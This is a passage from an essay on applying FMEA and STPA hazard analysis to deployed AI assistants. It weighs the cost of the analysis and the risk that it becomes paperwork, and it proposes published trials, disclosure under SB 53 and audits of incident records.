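With the first rule, the plant would have a false alarm about every 13 weeks. With the second, it would have one about every 63 weeks but would usually take longer to notice a real decline. The first rule seems better for a system that can contribute to an injury, provided that a review takes only an hour. If each false alarm takes the team several days to review, people will soon start to ignore the alarms.

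### Slow work and paperwork

The practical objection to this analysis is that it takes too long. Westgard gives a figure of 96 staff hours for a hospital FMEA. If the plant changed its assistant every week and repeated an analysis of that size each time, the work would take about 5,000 hours a year, or nearly three full-time employees, which is more than any plant would commit to one assistant.

It would not need to. Suppose 46 of the year's 52 changes only add or replace documents and take two hours each to check, while six affect the model, tools or permissions and take 20 hours each:

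(46 × 2) + (6 × 20) = 212 hours

This is manageable, but it depends on sorting the changes correctly. The plant's original hazard began with a routine document upload, which would fall into the two-hour group. The short check therefore has to include the right question, in this case whether anyone has removed the old revision.

Mylius makes a similar reply for STPA. A team can start with the loss that matters most and follow only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The team still has to draw a detailed control structure first, so the first loss takes the most work to analyse. Later losses take less because the diagram already exists. When something changes, the diagram also helps the team find the affected commands. Google's first trial took two engineers five months of part-time work, which is modest for a large company but considerable for a start-up.

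Companies could also share the work. Mylius gives the example of AUTOSAR, a common software architecture for cars. Its users report more reuse and lower development costs. AI developers could agree on standard diagrams and terms through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. But they would also share any omissions, such as the lack of an entry for out-of-date records in Schulker's list.

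Mylius also argues that defects cost much more to correct late in development than early. This is only partly true of AI-enabled systems. After launch, an engineer can reword an instruction or remove a permission in minutes, but may have to retrain the model to fix a fault in the training data. The argument is therefore stronger for the company that builds the model than for the plant that uses it.

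The risk that the analysis becomes mere paperwork is a more serious objection than cost, because a company can spend the money and still be no safer. Mylius cites the 2009 Nimrod Review, which drew lessons about safety cases from the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, and advises analysts to stay focused on action. Language models make this advice more important because a company can now use one to fill in a worksheet in minutes, show it to an auditor and never ask an engineer to read it. The best protection is probably to give each finding to someone with the authority to change the design and set a deadline for accepting or rejecting it.

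The objection is strong against repeating a complete analysis after every change, but much weaker against analyzing the worst losses carefully once and following up with short reviews. A company that rejects even that should explain how else it expects to find the hazards.

### What a company could publish

Mylius proposes a trial that would replace much of this argument with evidence. A developer would choose one threat and assign one or two people to analyse it with STPA. After a few weeks of training, they would interview colleagues who know the system, draw the control structure and list the loss scenarios. They would compare these scenarios with the hazards the company already knew about, add protections against the new ones, and repeat the analysis to see whether the protections worked. The company would record the cost throughout.

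Mylius would judge the trial by the number of new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses. Design changes would be a better measure, since it is easy to produce a long list of scenarios. Suppose an STPA takes 400 hours and finds 60 scenarios. The company already knew about 45 of them, and five of the other 15 lead to design changes, which works out to 80 hours per change. A workshop that took 100 hours and led to two changes would take only 50 hours per change, but the STPA might still be worth more if one of its five changes prevented a far worse loss. A company should therefore publish the severity of the problems it fixed along with the hours spent.

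SB 53 allows a company to remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, as long as it describes what it removed and why. A developer could likewise withhold its failure scenarios and still publish the hours spent on the analysis, the number of design changes and the kind of loss each change addressed. Reports of failed trials would be as useful as reports of successful ones, because other companies could avoid a method that found nothing new.

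Government incident data will help less. From 2028, the office that administers New York's law must produce an annual report on safety incidents, but the text from the New York State Senate specifies anonymised and aggregated information. Nobody could use the report to check whether a particular company had foreseen a particular incident. An auditor with access to the company's records could check this by comparing each incident with the version of the analysis in use that day.

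The same auditor could test whether the analysis is current by choosing twenty recent changes to the system at random, including changes to permissions and staffing. For each one, the company would have to show who reviewed the analysis, how long after the change, and what they altered.
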